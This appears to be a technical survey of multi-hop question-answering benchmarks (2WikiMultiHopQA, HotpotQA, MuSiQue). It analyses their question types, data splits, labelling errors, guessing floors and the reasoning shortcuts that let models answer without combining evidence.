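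Type matching blocks a cue that a model has learned to rely on, but the model can learn other cues if it trains on similar data. The training questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA also have type-matched distractors, so a system trained on them has had many chances to learn them. The method is also limited to the 50 paragraphs that the initial search retrieves using the question's words.

### Counts and the split

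| Type | Questions | Share | Average question length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | 45% | 11.4 |
| Comparison | 57,989 | 30% | 12.0 |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | 21% | 17.0 |
| Inference | 7,478 | 4% | 8.4 |
| All | 192,606 | 100% | 12.6 |

Yes/no answers make up 31% of the total. Only comparison and bridge-comparison questions can have them, so about three in five of those questions are yes/no. Most of these answers were originally "no", because two entities picked at random seldom match, and the team later rebalanced the set. Another 13.5% of answers are films. The second relation in a chain never leads to a film, so these answers must also come from comparisons, where the system chooses between two titles in the question. Yes/no and film answers together make up about 45% of the dataset, and a system that guessed at random between the two options on these questions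 would score about 22 points of exact match overall.

The team divided the questions using a single-hop model, which reads each paragraph separately. In five-fold cross-validation, the model solved 154,878 of them, or 80%, and all of these went into the training data. That share is high for questions that had passed checks designed to make two paragraphs necessary, and it implies that many of them can be solved without combining evidence from both.

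The other 37,728 questions were divided equally among a hard part of the training data, the development set and the test set, with 12,576 in each. The single-hop model therefore failed only about 8% of the training questions, but all of the development and test questions. HotpotQA also excludes easier questions from its test data, but the model used to sort them received all the paragraphs together.

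The split also changed the mix of question types. Compositional and inference questions make up 49% of the whole dataset but 54% of the development set, where Bänziger and colleagues count 6,785 of them.

### Wrong labels and human scores

The program marks the first sentence in the subject's paragraph that contains the object's name as the supporting fact, whether or not it expresses the triple. This works for Lord William Beauclerk, whose paragraph identifies his mother by describing him as the son of Charles Beauclerk and his wife Lady Diana de Vere. It fails for Rakel Dink, whose spouse in Wikidata is Hrant Dink, because the first sentence containing his name only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation.

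The team used several heuristics to remove questions where the text did not support the triple, then checked 100 random training questions by hand and found eight that still had this problem. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The answer's name still appears in the text, so a system can often get these questions right by guessing. They may therefore reward guesswork as well as penalise careful readers.

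Bänziger and colleagues adapted the development set for a different task, in which a system gets both ends of a chain and has to explain how they are connected. They automatically checked whether every word of the bridge entity's name appears in both documents it is supposed to connect. For 95 of the 6,785 two-step questions (1.4%), at least one of the documents was missing part of the name, so no document supported at least one link in the chain. Removing these questions barely affected their system's scores. Their checks also found unsupported links in 312 of 2,066 questions in MuSiQue, another multi-hop benchmark.

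The 1.4% is consistent with the earlier 8%, because matching words is a much weaker test than reading the sentence. The Rakel Dink sentence would count as support because it contains "Hrant Dink". The program that generated the dataset had already required names to appear in the text, so a low figure is expected, and most of the remaining errors are probably ones that only a reader would notice.

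The human scores come from graduate students who answered 100 test questions, three students to each question, using the same paragraphs a system would get. They averaged 82.3 F1 and 80.7 exact match. Taking the best of the three answers to each question gives an upper bound of 91.8 F1 and 91.0 exact match.

These numbers are easier to interpret than HotpotQA's because the students worked under roughly the same conditions as a system. HotpotQA's upper bound of 98.8 measures people's agreement with each other, while 2WikiMultiHopQA's measures their agreement with an answer from a database. This could explain much of the gap between the two bounds.

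The exact-match upper bound is 91.0 because none of the three students gave the reference answer on nine of the 100 questions. Those nine questions add only 0.8 points to the F1 upper bound, so the students' answers shared almost no words with the reference answers, which rules out small differences such as a missing middle name or another date format. The team suspects mismatches between Wikipedia and Wikidata, and nine in 100 is close to the rate of mismatches they found by hand. If they are right, a system that scores well above 92 has probably learned to predict what Wikidata contains even where the paragraphs don't support it.

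### What templates gain and lose

The main advantage of generating questions is their known structure. Every question comes with its type, bridge entities and evidence triples, so researchers can score the intermediate steps as well as the answer. For HotpotQA, people had to add this information later, and the R4C project did so for only 4,588 questions. The known structure also makes 2WikiMultiHopQA easy to reuse. Bänziger and colleagues could read the start, middle and end of each chain from the triples, whereas for some MuSiQue questions they needed a language model to identify the starting point.

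Templates also avoid a problem with questions that people write while looking at the text, which tend to borrow its wording. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, counted questions that repeat most of the important words around the answer, so that a system could find the answer by matching words. They found 151 among 715 bridge questions from HotpotQA (21%), but only 56 among 5,791 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (1%). The second count may cover the wrong questions, because the development set has 6,785 compositional and inference questions, while 5,791 is its number of comparison and bridge-comparison questions.

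Generating questions from templates limits their variety. Each compositional template produced about 109 questions on average, and each bridge-comparison template produced about 650. The team split the data by question rather than by template, so a system trained on the 167,454 training questions has very likely seen nearly every pattern in the test set many times. It can learn which pair of relations each pattern calls for, and then it needs to understand little else in the question. Some patterns are ungrammatical, such as one that begins "Which film whose director was born first". Others include a full article title, such as "Whispers (1990 Film)", which probably makes the first paragraph easier to find than a question in ordinary English would.

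The questions also cover a narrow range of facts. Ho and colleagues found 33 relation labels in 2WikiMultiHopQA's training data, one of which means "no relation", compared with 2,526 in the R4C subset of HotpotQA. These counts overstate the difference, because R4C's workers described relations in their own words, so many of the 2,526 labels must overlap in meaning. Even so, 2WikiMultiHopQA has few enough relations for a system to learn each one separately.

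Many of these relations also tend to appear in the same place. Wikipedia biographies normally open with dates of birth and death, so in comparison questions most of the facts a system needs are in the first sentence of a paragraph. To test whether a trained model depended on this, Ho and colleagues added one unrelated sentence to every paragraph. The model's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 13% of its original value, compared with 3% for a similar model on the HotpotQA subset. Comparison questions accounted for most of the 2WikiMultiHopQA drop. The extra sentence changed none of the facts, so the model had been relying partly on where answers usually appear.

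## The logical structure of bridge, comparison and compositional questions

2WikiMultiHopQA's questions come from templates, so the reasoning behind each one can be written as a short formula. The same formulas fit most HotpotQA questions. Below, $r(e)$ means the value of relation $r$ for entity $e$, so director(*Tenet*) is Christopher Nolan.

### Five formulas

A chain looks up an entity and then looks up a fact about that entity:

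$$r_2(r_1(e))$$

2WikiMultiHopQA calls chain questions compositional. One example is "Why did the founder of Versus die?" Versus is a fashion line, its founder was Gianni Versace, and he died in a shooting. In the notation above, the answer is cause of death(founder(Versus)).

An inference question needs the same two lookups but replaces both relations with one word:

$$r(e), \quad \text{where } r(e) = r_2(r_1(e))$$

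The answer to the question about Dambar Shah's grandchild, for example, is child(child(Dambar Shah)). It isn't always obvious how to expand a relation word like "grandchild". *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* lists rules in which "sibling" can mean a father's child, a mother's child or a sibling's sibling, and only the paragraphs show which expansion can be used. Another rule finds a person's mother through a sibling, so the question "Who is this person's mother?" looks like a single-hop question.

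An intersection question asks for the entity that meets two conditions:

$$\text{the } x \text{ such that } P(x) \text{ and } Q(x)$$

Mavi and colleagues give the example of the only person to have won both an Olympic medal and a Nobel Prize, Philip Noel-Baker.

A comparison question looks up the same property of two entities and applies an operation $f$ to the two values:

$$f(r(a), r(b))$$

"Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" needs two dates of birth, and $f$ picks the entity with the earlier one.

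A bridge-comparison question does the same with the results of two chains:

$$f(r_2(r_1(a)),\; r_2(r_1(b)))$$

An example is "Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?" Damien Chazelle, who directed *La La Land*, was born in 1985, and Christopher Nolan, who directed *Tenet*, was born in 1970, so the answer is *Tenet*.

HotpotQA's questions fit these formulas less neatly, because people wrote them freely. The Malfunkshun question is a chain, but its first step is an intersection that identifies Andrew Wood as the person who belonged to Mother Love Bone and died just before *Apple* came out.

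The chain formula also assumes that the first lookup has a single result. *DiscoLoop*, a 2026 study of two-hop reasoning, includes this requirement in its definition of a two-hop question, but HotpotQA has no such rule. One HotpotQA question asks which animal races for a national title as part of a post-season college football game. There are many post-season games, and a reader can identify the right one only by finding the one with an animal race.

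In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) tested how well HotpotQA's chains split into separate steps. They gave people the two sub-questions for each of 50 chains, without the original question. People failed on 15 of the 50. Eight failures came from wrong or differently worded reference answers, human mistakes and a confusing question. The other seven came from the split, including three in which the first sub-question had several possible answers.

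### Which steps depend on earlier ones

| Type | Order of the steps | Entities the question names | Final operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (compositional) | The second lookup needs the result of the first | $e$, but not the bridge entity | Lookup |
| Inference | Same as a chain, once the system has expanded the relation word | $e$, but not the bridge entity | Lookup |
| Intersection | Either condition first | Usually one in each condition, but not the answer | Overlap of two sets |
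| Comparison | Either lookup first | $a$ and $b$ | Ordering, logical test or equality test |
| Bridge-comparison | Either chain first, but each chain in order | $a$ and $b$, but neither bridge entity | Ordering or equality test |

*MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the multi-hop benchmark of that name, represents this kind of dependence as a graph. Each sub-question is a node, and an arrow runs from one sub-question to another that needs its answer. A chain has one arrow, a comparison has none between its two lookups, and a bridge-comparison has two separate arrows. A bridge-comparison therefore takes four lookups but only two rounds, the same as a chain.

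Systems can save time on questions whose sub-questions are independent. *ParallelSearch* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to recognise these sub-questions and search for their answers simultaneously. On such questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and a third dataset, the trained model needed fewer rounds of searching than the baseline and scored about 3% higher on average. The two lookups of a chain can't be run simultaneously, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

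When a question doesn't name an entity in its chain, the evidence is also harder to find, which is why the full-wiki setting lowered HotpotQA scores mostly on bridge questions. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) describes a question whose bridge entities are the musician Kevin Drew and the city of Toronto. A search for passages similar to the question returned ones about greyhound dogs, a Greyhound coach and a person named Darling, because they shared words with the question. On MuSiQue's three-hop questions, a single search of this kind found all the evidence only 7% of the time.

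A chain question tests whether a system can identify an unnamed entity and use it in the next lookup. A comparison question names its entities, so it tests instead whether the system can look up two facts about them, keep those facts apart and apply the right operation.

That operation can be demanding in its own right. Min, Zhong and colleagues list ten operations for HotpotQA's comparison questions, in three groups:

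| Group | Question | Values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Whether the Battle of Stones River came before the Battle of Saipan | 1862, 1944 | Yes |
| Logical test | Which of Atsushi Ogata and Ralpha Smart graduated from Harvard College | Yes, no | Atsushi Ogata |
| Equality or overlap | Whether Cardinal Health and Kansas City Southern are in the same state | Ohio, Missouri | No |

Sometimes the text doesn't state the values to be compared. One question asks which of two magazines has had more previous names, so a system has to count them. Another asks which of two pizza chains is in more cities. One paragraph gives nine restaurants for the first chain, while the other only describes the second as a large chain in the western United States.

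An ordering question always requires both values, although they may not need to be exact. Knowing roughly when Arthur Conan Doyle and Penelope Lively lived is enough to decide who was born first. A chain question whose answer was either date of birth would require the exact date. Min, Wallace and colleagues automatically classified 45% of HotpotQA's comparison questions as orderings. Most of the rest can be answered from one paragraph in some or all cases.

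### What the labels cover

| Structure | HotpotQA's label | 2WikiMultiHopQA's label |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with both relations stated | Bridge | Compositional |
| Chain with one relation stated or implied | Bridge | Inference |
| Intersection | Bridge | None |
| Comparison of two named entities | Comparison | Comparison |
| Comparison of two unnamed entities | None | Bridge-comparison |

The 2WikiMultiHopQA paper describes compositional and inference questions as the two subtypes of bridge question. This is true of its dataset, but HotpotQA's "bridge" label also covers intersections. In the development and test sample that Yang and colleagues classified, 15 of the 65 multi-hop questions that weren't comparisons were intersections. Min, Zhong and colleagues found a slightly higher share in another sample, so a reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of HotpotQA's multi-hop bridge questions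 are intersections.

HotpotQA's inferred-property questions are the closest match to 2WikiMultiHopQA's inference questions. One asks which country the Selun is in. The reader learns from one paragraph that this mountain is in the canton of St. Gallen, and from another that the canton is in Switzerland. The question mentions one relation but needs two lookups, as does "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" However, the HotpotQA examples are mainly about places, while most of 2WikiMultiHopQA's rules are about families.

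This makes it misleading to compare "bridge" scores across the two datasets. Suppose a system correctly answers 60% of chains and 90% of intersections. If a quarter of HotpotQA's bridge questions are intersections and the rest are chains, the system scores 67.5% on them. It scores 60% on the bridge questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which are all chains. The 7.5-point gap comes from the mix of questions rather than a difference in multi-hop ability, since the system is equally good at chains in both datasets.

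Overall scores on the two benchmarks are hard to compare because the mix of question types differs. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 46% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's development set, while comparison questions make up about 20% of HotpotQA's.

Labels also change meaning between papers. *HopWeaver* (2025), which presents a program that writes multi-hop questions, treats 2WikiMultiHopQA's compositional questions as the counterpart of its own bridge questions and leaves out the inference questions. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) report that language models followed the correct steps on 94–100% of "bridge questions". They mean bridge-comparison questions, mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the figure doesn't cover HotpotQA's bridge questions. Their table of examples also misidentifies the bridge entity in a question about the death of the founder of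 Versus. It lists Versus instead of the founder, Gianni Versace, whom the question doesn't name.

A question's wording may not be enough to identify its structure. Min, Zhong and colleagues built a system that split each HotpotQA question in several ways, answered every version and chose the best result. It scored 70.6 F1, compared with 63.6 when it had to choose the question's type from the question alone before answering. Some of the difference may come from having several answers to choose from.

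### Three meanings of "compositional"

Compositional questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA differ from inference questions in that no single relation covers both steps. English has the word "grandfather" for a father's father but no word for a distributor's founder. The chain of steps has the same form in both types, so the distinction depends on vocabulary.

Other researchers use "compositional" for any question built from simpler parts. In this sense, nearly all the questions in both benchmarks are compositional, including the comparisons. Min, Wallace and colleagues use the word this way in the title *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their paper is about HotpotQA and came out a year before 2WikiMultiHopQA, so its findings aren't about that benchmark's "compositional" question type.

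The third meaning is an ability, usually called compositional generalisation: combining familiar parts in ways that are new to the system. Whether a question tests this depends on what the system saw in training as well as on the question. There are at least three degrees of novelty:

- The entities are new, but the pair of relations is familiar. A system might have learned from many questions about founders' causes of death and then get one about a different founder.
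- The pair of relations is new, although the system has seen each relation separately. *A Two-Stage Approach towards Generalization in Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) created such a test from MetaQA, a dataset about films. It removed two relation pairs, such as actor to film to director, from the two-hop training questions and kept 1,361 questions with those pairs for testing.
- The facts are new to combination. The system has learned each one separately but has never seen any of them used in a two-step question. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tests this with a separate set of entities that appear in training only in single facts.

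2WikiMultiHopQA's standard split mostly tests the first of these, because the training questions very likely cover nearly every template in the test set, and so nearly every pair of relations. For this reason, *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models using Soft Prompts* (2023), which used the compositional and inference questions closed-book, describes its setup as only a partial version of stricter generalisation tests.

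The evidence triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA would let researchers make a stricter split by withholding chosen relation pairs from training. This would be much harder with HotpotQA, because most of its questions have no relation labels. Even then, the split would be informative only for systems whose other training data are known, since a large language model has probably read many sentences that combine the withheld relations.

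Researchers therefore often use invented facts to test this ability cleanly. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The models had to answer without writing down any reasoning. After very long training, they were almost perfect on new two-step chains of facts that had appeared in other chains. On chains of facts they had seen only individually, their accuracy stayed at zero, even after two million training steps. On comparisons, the models did generalise to facts they had seen only individually.

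The difference follows from the structure of the questions. Wang and colleagues found that the network did the first lookup of a chain in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. The network did not store a fact in the upper layers if that fact had never served as a second step in training, so it could not retrieve the fact there. For a comparison question, the network can do both lookups at the same stage, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts in the upper layers.

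More recent work has found the same weakness in chained questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but usually failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. These results apply to models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes "Gianni Versace" before looking up how he died then has only a single-hop question left to answer. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports that training models to write out their steps made them learn faster and generalise better.

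### What a guess is worth

Most comparison and bridge-comparison questions are either yes/no questions or choices between two named entities. A guesser has a 50% chance on either form, provided the yes/no answers are balanced. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) needed only four outcomes for the last step of both question types: equal, not equal, the first option or the second. The exceptions are questions such as which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, where the answer isn't in the question.

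For chains, inference questions and intersections, the answer could be almost any name, date or place, so a blind guess is almost never right. A guess based on the supplied paragraphs can be much more likely to be right. For example, if a question asks for a city and the ten paragraphs mention only three, a system that picks one of them at random has a one-in-three chance.

These floors change what a score means. Suppose a system gets each lookup right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and guesses whenever any lookup fails. Its expected score is $p^2$ on chains, where guesses earn nothing. On two-option questions it is

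$$p^n + \frac{1 - p^n}{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of lookups.

| Type | Lookups | Blind guess | Score if $p = 0.9$ | Score if $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or inference | 2 | about 0 | 81 | 64 |
| Comparison | 2 | 50 | 91 | 82 |
| Bridge-comparison | 4 | 50 | 83 | 70 |

The system scores higher on bridge-comparison questions than on chain questions, even though bridge-comparison questions need twice as many lookups. A high bridge-comparison score is therefore weaker evidence of multi-hop ability than it appears.

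On HotpotQA's development set, which has fewer comparison questions, guessing can add at most about 10 points to the overall score, less than half of what it adds on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Actual systems sometimes score close to what guessing would earn. For example, Min, Wallace and colleagues' model, which couldn't combine paragraphs, had an F1 of 54.5 on HotpotQA's ordering questions.

A system can also score well below 50 on two-option questions. The 2WikiMultiHopQA baseline had an F1 of 27.9 on comparisons and 20.5 on bridge-comparisons, probably because the test set contains only questions that a single-hop model had answered wrongly. If that model used a cue to choose between the two options, the cue points to the wrong option in the questions it failed, so another model that relies on the same cue will do worse than chance.

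One way to detect guessing is to ask each question again with the operation reversed. Min, Zhong and colleagues did this with 665 HotpotQA comparisons, for example by changing "born earlier" to "born later", and scored each pair by the worse of its two answers. Random guessing would earn about 25 points. BERT, then a widely used language model, scored 54.7 F1 on the original questions but only 19.3 on the pairs, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both versions. Their own system, which looked up the two values separately and then applied the operation, scored 67.8 on the originals and 55.8 on the pairs.

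## Answering without joining the evidence

A system that can see the paragraphs may find the answer to a bridge question without identifying the bridge entity. Several teams showed in 2019 that HotpotQA often allows this. Researchers have since tried to measure how often systems do it.

### Three shortcuts

A reader can sometimes answer without joining the evidence because the ten paragraphs contain only one thing of the kind the question asks for. One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The reader is meant to use the film's paragraph to identify her as Shirley Temple. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min and colleagues point out that only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. The question about the bonobo's former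 name has the same weakness.

Another shortcut exists when a question gives more clues than it needs. One question asks for the American industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Henry J. Kaiser was the only founder of Kaiser Ventures, so the shipbuilding clue is unnecessary. Better distractors would not remove this shortcut, because the first clue identifies Kaiser whatever the other paragraphs contain.

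The third way to answer without joining the evidence is to match words in the question to a single sentence. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) describes a question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A reader is supposed to find that the father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up his award, "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one sentence in the ten paragraphs mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, and it contains the answer. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) gives a similar example. The question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and one sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi.

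Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague, and give the Corliss Archer question as a good example because "government position" offers few words to match. Min and colleagues list the same question as one with a shortcut. Both can be right, because vague wording makes word matching harder but doesn't help if the paragraphs contain only one candidate answer.

### How much of HotpotQA has a shortcut

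Min and colleagues estimated this with their single-paragraph model. For each paragraph, the model used BERT to produce an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. The model scored 67.1 F1 on the development set. This was close to the result of the best system in their comparison, which could combine paragraphs and scored 69.8 F1 on the test set.

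The model still scored 52.1 with only five words of each question, starting from the question word. Those five words often reveal little more than the type of answer required, such as a city or a government position.

People can use the same shortcuts. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions. Another group answered the same questions with the eight distractors but only one of the two gold paragraphs, the one containing the answer. They scored 82.1, about 5 points lower.

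To find out why, Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions along with their distractors:

| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors offer no serious alternative | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

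By this count, 69% of bridge questions have a shortcut. Yang and colleagues classed only 6% of their sample as single-hop, but they were classifying the reasoning a question called for, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader given these ten paragraphs could answer without all of that reasoning.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Orderings always need both paragraphs, and the researchers' automatic rules class another 36% of comparison questions as sometimes needing both and 17% as never needing both. The single-paragraph model scored 56.2 F1 on the questions that sometimes need both, little better than guessing between two options, and 70.5 on those classed as never needing both. The 17% is probably too high, because the rules count every question about a shared property as single-hop. A reader who knows only Willi Forst's professions, for example,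 can't tell which one he shared with Elmer Clifton.

More distractors helped less than one might expect. When the model was given 500 paragraphs found by search plus the two gold paragraphs, it scored 53.1 F1. The search picks paragraphs that resemble the question, so even hundreds of them may contain few other plausible answers. Without the added gold paragraphs, the score fell to 39.1, which suggests that low full-wiki scores reflect failed searches more than the need to combine facts.

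Chen and Durrett's model scored each sentence separately. It only had to pick a sentence containing the answer, and it did so for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough, it reached 88.0%. They acknowledge that this measure overstates what a single-hop system could do, because the chosen sentence may contain several plausible answers.

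They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model given only the question and the ten options was right 68.0% of the time, and one also given the paragraphs was right 70.0% of the time. Most of the random entities are presumably of the wrong type, so a question whose answer is a city may have only one or two cities among its options.

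### Whether models take the shortcuts

A deliberately limited model's success on a question doesn't show how a more capable model answers it. A person who could have guessed the answer from one paragraph may still read both. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction between being able to cheat and actually cheating.

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical pattern in the data that lets a model do well without learning everything the task was meant to require. One way to check whether a model relies on a shortcut is to test it on data where the pattern leads to a wrong answer. If the model depends on the pattern, its score should fall.

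Jiang and Bansal produced data of this kind for HotpotQA. They first read 50 bridge questions and found that 26 had a word-matching shortcut. They then wrote a program to add fake paragraphs, which works as follows for a question about where Sachin Warrier's former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, has its headquarters:

1. It copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer, Mumbai.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word, here Delhi.
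3. It replaces the paragraph's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title from the dataset. The fake company becomes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited".
4. If the copy mentions the title of the other gold paragraph, it replaces that too, so that no chain leads from the question to the fake answer.
5. It swaps the fake for one of the ordinary distractors, along with another paragraph that mentions the random title, so that a model can't spot fakes by their unfamiliar names.

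A reader who looks for "headquartered" now finds both Mumbai and Delhi, and needs to know who employs Warrier to tell which is right. In a check of 50 altered questions, none of the fakes made a second answer correct.

When Jiang and Bansal included four fake paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contained the answer, the exact-match score of a model based on HotpotQA's 2018 baseline fell from 42.3 to 26.7. They left comparison questions unchanged, so the score on bridge questions alone must have fallen by about 20 points. A version also trained to mark the supporting facts fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0. When this version got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without the fakes, its new answer overlapped a fake paragraph 96% of the time.

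The model had therefore relied heavily on matching words. Training on similar fakes raised its score on the altered questions from 26.7 to 37.7, which could mean that it had started to follow the chain or had learned to recognise fakes. It might have recognised them by odd names, such as "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" for a consultancy. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model, which had no way of following a chain, also recovered much of its score after training on harder distractors.

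Adding paragraphs cannot fix some questions, such as who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. A single paragraph about *The Babadook* identifies it as Kent's directorial debut and lists its producers, so a second paragraph is unnecessary no matter what else is added.

### The disconnected-reasoning probe

Trivedi and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any model and wouldn't require writing fake paragraphs. They define disconnected reasoning as handling each piece of evidence independently, never using one to select or interpret another. Their example question asks which country became independent when the cold war began. The answer is India, and the year is 1947. A model should use the date the cold war began to choose the country. But only one of the supplied facts mentions a country's independence together with a date, so a model can choose India without using the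 date of the cold war.

The probe tests for this as follows:

1. Remove the gold paragraph about the cold war and run the model. Record its answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one about India, and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model was more confident in, and score it. The model never had both paragraphs at once, so it can't have got the answer by joining them.
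4. Compare this with the model's ordinary score on the same question, and count the lower of the two as disconnected.

If $s_i$ is the ordinary F1 on question $i$ and $d_i$ is the F1 from step 3, the model's disconnected score over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(s_i, d_i)$$

The rest of the ordinary score is credited to combining facts. Two gold paragraphs can be split into two groups in only one way, and $n$ paragraphs can be split in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways. A bridge-comparison question has four gold paragraphs, so there are seven possible splits. The model gets credit for the split on which it does best.

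XLNet, a strong language model of the time, had an ordinary F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Subtracting its disconnected score leaves 17.5 points, about the same as for a much simpler model based on the 2018 baseline. Nearly all of XLNet's apparent gain over the simpler model therefore came from questions that could be answered without seeing both paragraphs together. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a model that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on the ordinary test.

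The probe comes closer to showing what a model does, but it isn't conclusive. A careful reader who has to name a country without the cold war paragraph will also say India, but might well have checked the date if the paragraph had been there. Trivedi and colleagues also note that a model may already know the missing fact, and the probe would penalise it even if it connected that fact to the others correctly. So 17.5 is probably too low an estimate of how much XLNet gained by combining facts.

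To address this, the researchers made three versions of each question, one with both gold paragraphs and two that each lack a different one. The model must also say whether the evidence in each version is sufficient, and it gets credit for its answer only if it judges all three correctly. A model that picks India without looking for the date of the cold war has no basis for detecting that the date is missing. When the researchers trained XLNet specifically to answer without joining facts, it scored 59.8 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the modified test.

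### Does 2WikiMultiHopQA require more joining?

2WikiMultiHopQA came out the same year, with name checks and type-matched distractors designed to remove such shortcuts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* tests the dataset with a single-hop BERT model like Min and colleagues'. The model scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper cites this 8.7-point gap as evidence that many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need multi-hop reasoning.

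That conclusion does not account for how the team chose its test questions, all of which a single-hop model had already failed. That model averaged 86.7 F1 on the whole dataset, while a model of the same kind scored 55.9 on the test set drawn from those failures. Since these two scores differ by 31 points, selection can easily account for a gap of 8.7.

HotpotQA's filter would have removed some questions with single-paragraph shortcuts, though it wasn't aimed at them. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both datasets or to neither. The gap shows that 2WikiMultiHopQA's test set is somewhat harder for single-hop models. It doesn't show that the method of writing the questions is the reason, and the 86.7 figure is strong evidence that it isn't.

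The newly trained model's 55.9 is also high for questions drawn from those a similar model had failed. That first model must have averaged at least about 32 F1 on the questions it failed, because its overall score was 86.7 and it could have scored no more than 100 on the 80.4% it solved. Some of its failures were probably near misses or bad luck, so failing the filter is weak evidence that a question needs two paragraphs.

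### MuSiQue's filters and a three-way comparison

*MuSiQue*, a later benchmark from the same team, is built around the disconnected-reasoning probe. It takes single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joins them when the answer to one appears in another. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be joined with a question about who succeeded Sam Nujoma to form a question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia.

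The paper explains the aim with a simple model. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability $p$, so it completes a chain of $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. If $p = 0.9$, following the chain succeeds 81% of the time for two steps but only 66% for four. A longer chain therefore makes the shortcut more likely to beat following the chain, unless the question writer also keeps $r$ low.

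Two filters are meant to do that, both based on Longformer, a language model that can read long inputs:

- **The first step must need its paragraph.** The researchers ask the first question with no paragraphs at all. If the models' answers average an F1 of 0.5 or more, they drop it. About a quarter of first questions failed.
- **The last step must need the first.** They delete the bridge entity from the second question and supply its gold paragraph with nine distractors. If the models can still find the answer, they drop it. Only 26.5% of second questions survived.

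For example, the second filter catches a HotpotQA question that identifies Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and asks which satirical novel he was best known for. With Vonnegut's name deleted, the question becomes which satirical novel someone was best known for, and the supplied paragraphs mention only one such person.

MuSiQue also gives each question 20 paragraphs and draws its distractors from the gold paragraphs of other questions. The training questions share no single-hop question, intermediate answer or gold paragraph with the test questions. Crowd workers then wrote the final wording of the 24,814 questions, each of which takes two to four steps to answer.

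The researchers compared the three benchmarks using the same models, 20,000 training questions from each, and the same human workers. All scores are answer F1:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model trained on the disconnected-reasoning probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
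| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

On this evidence, 2WikiMultiHopQA is only slightly harder than HotpotQA to answer without joining the evidence. The two differ by 4.7 points on the single-paragraph test, about half the gap in the earlier comparison. The human score for HotpotQA is well below the usual 91.4, as expected when people answer under the same conditions as a system.

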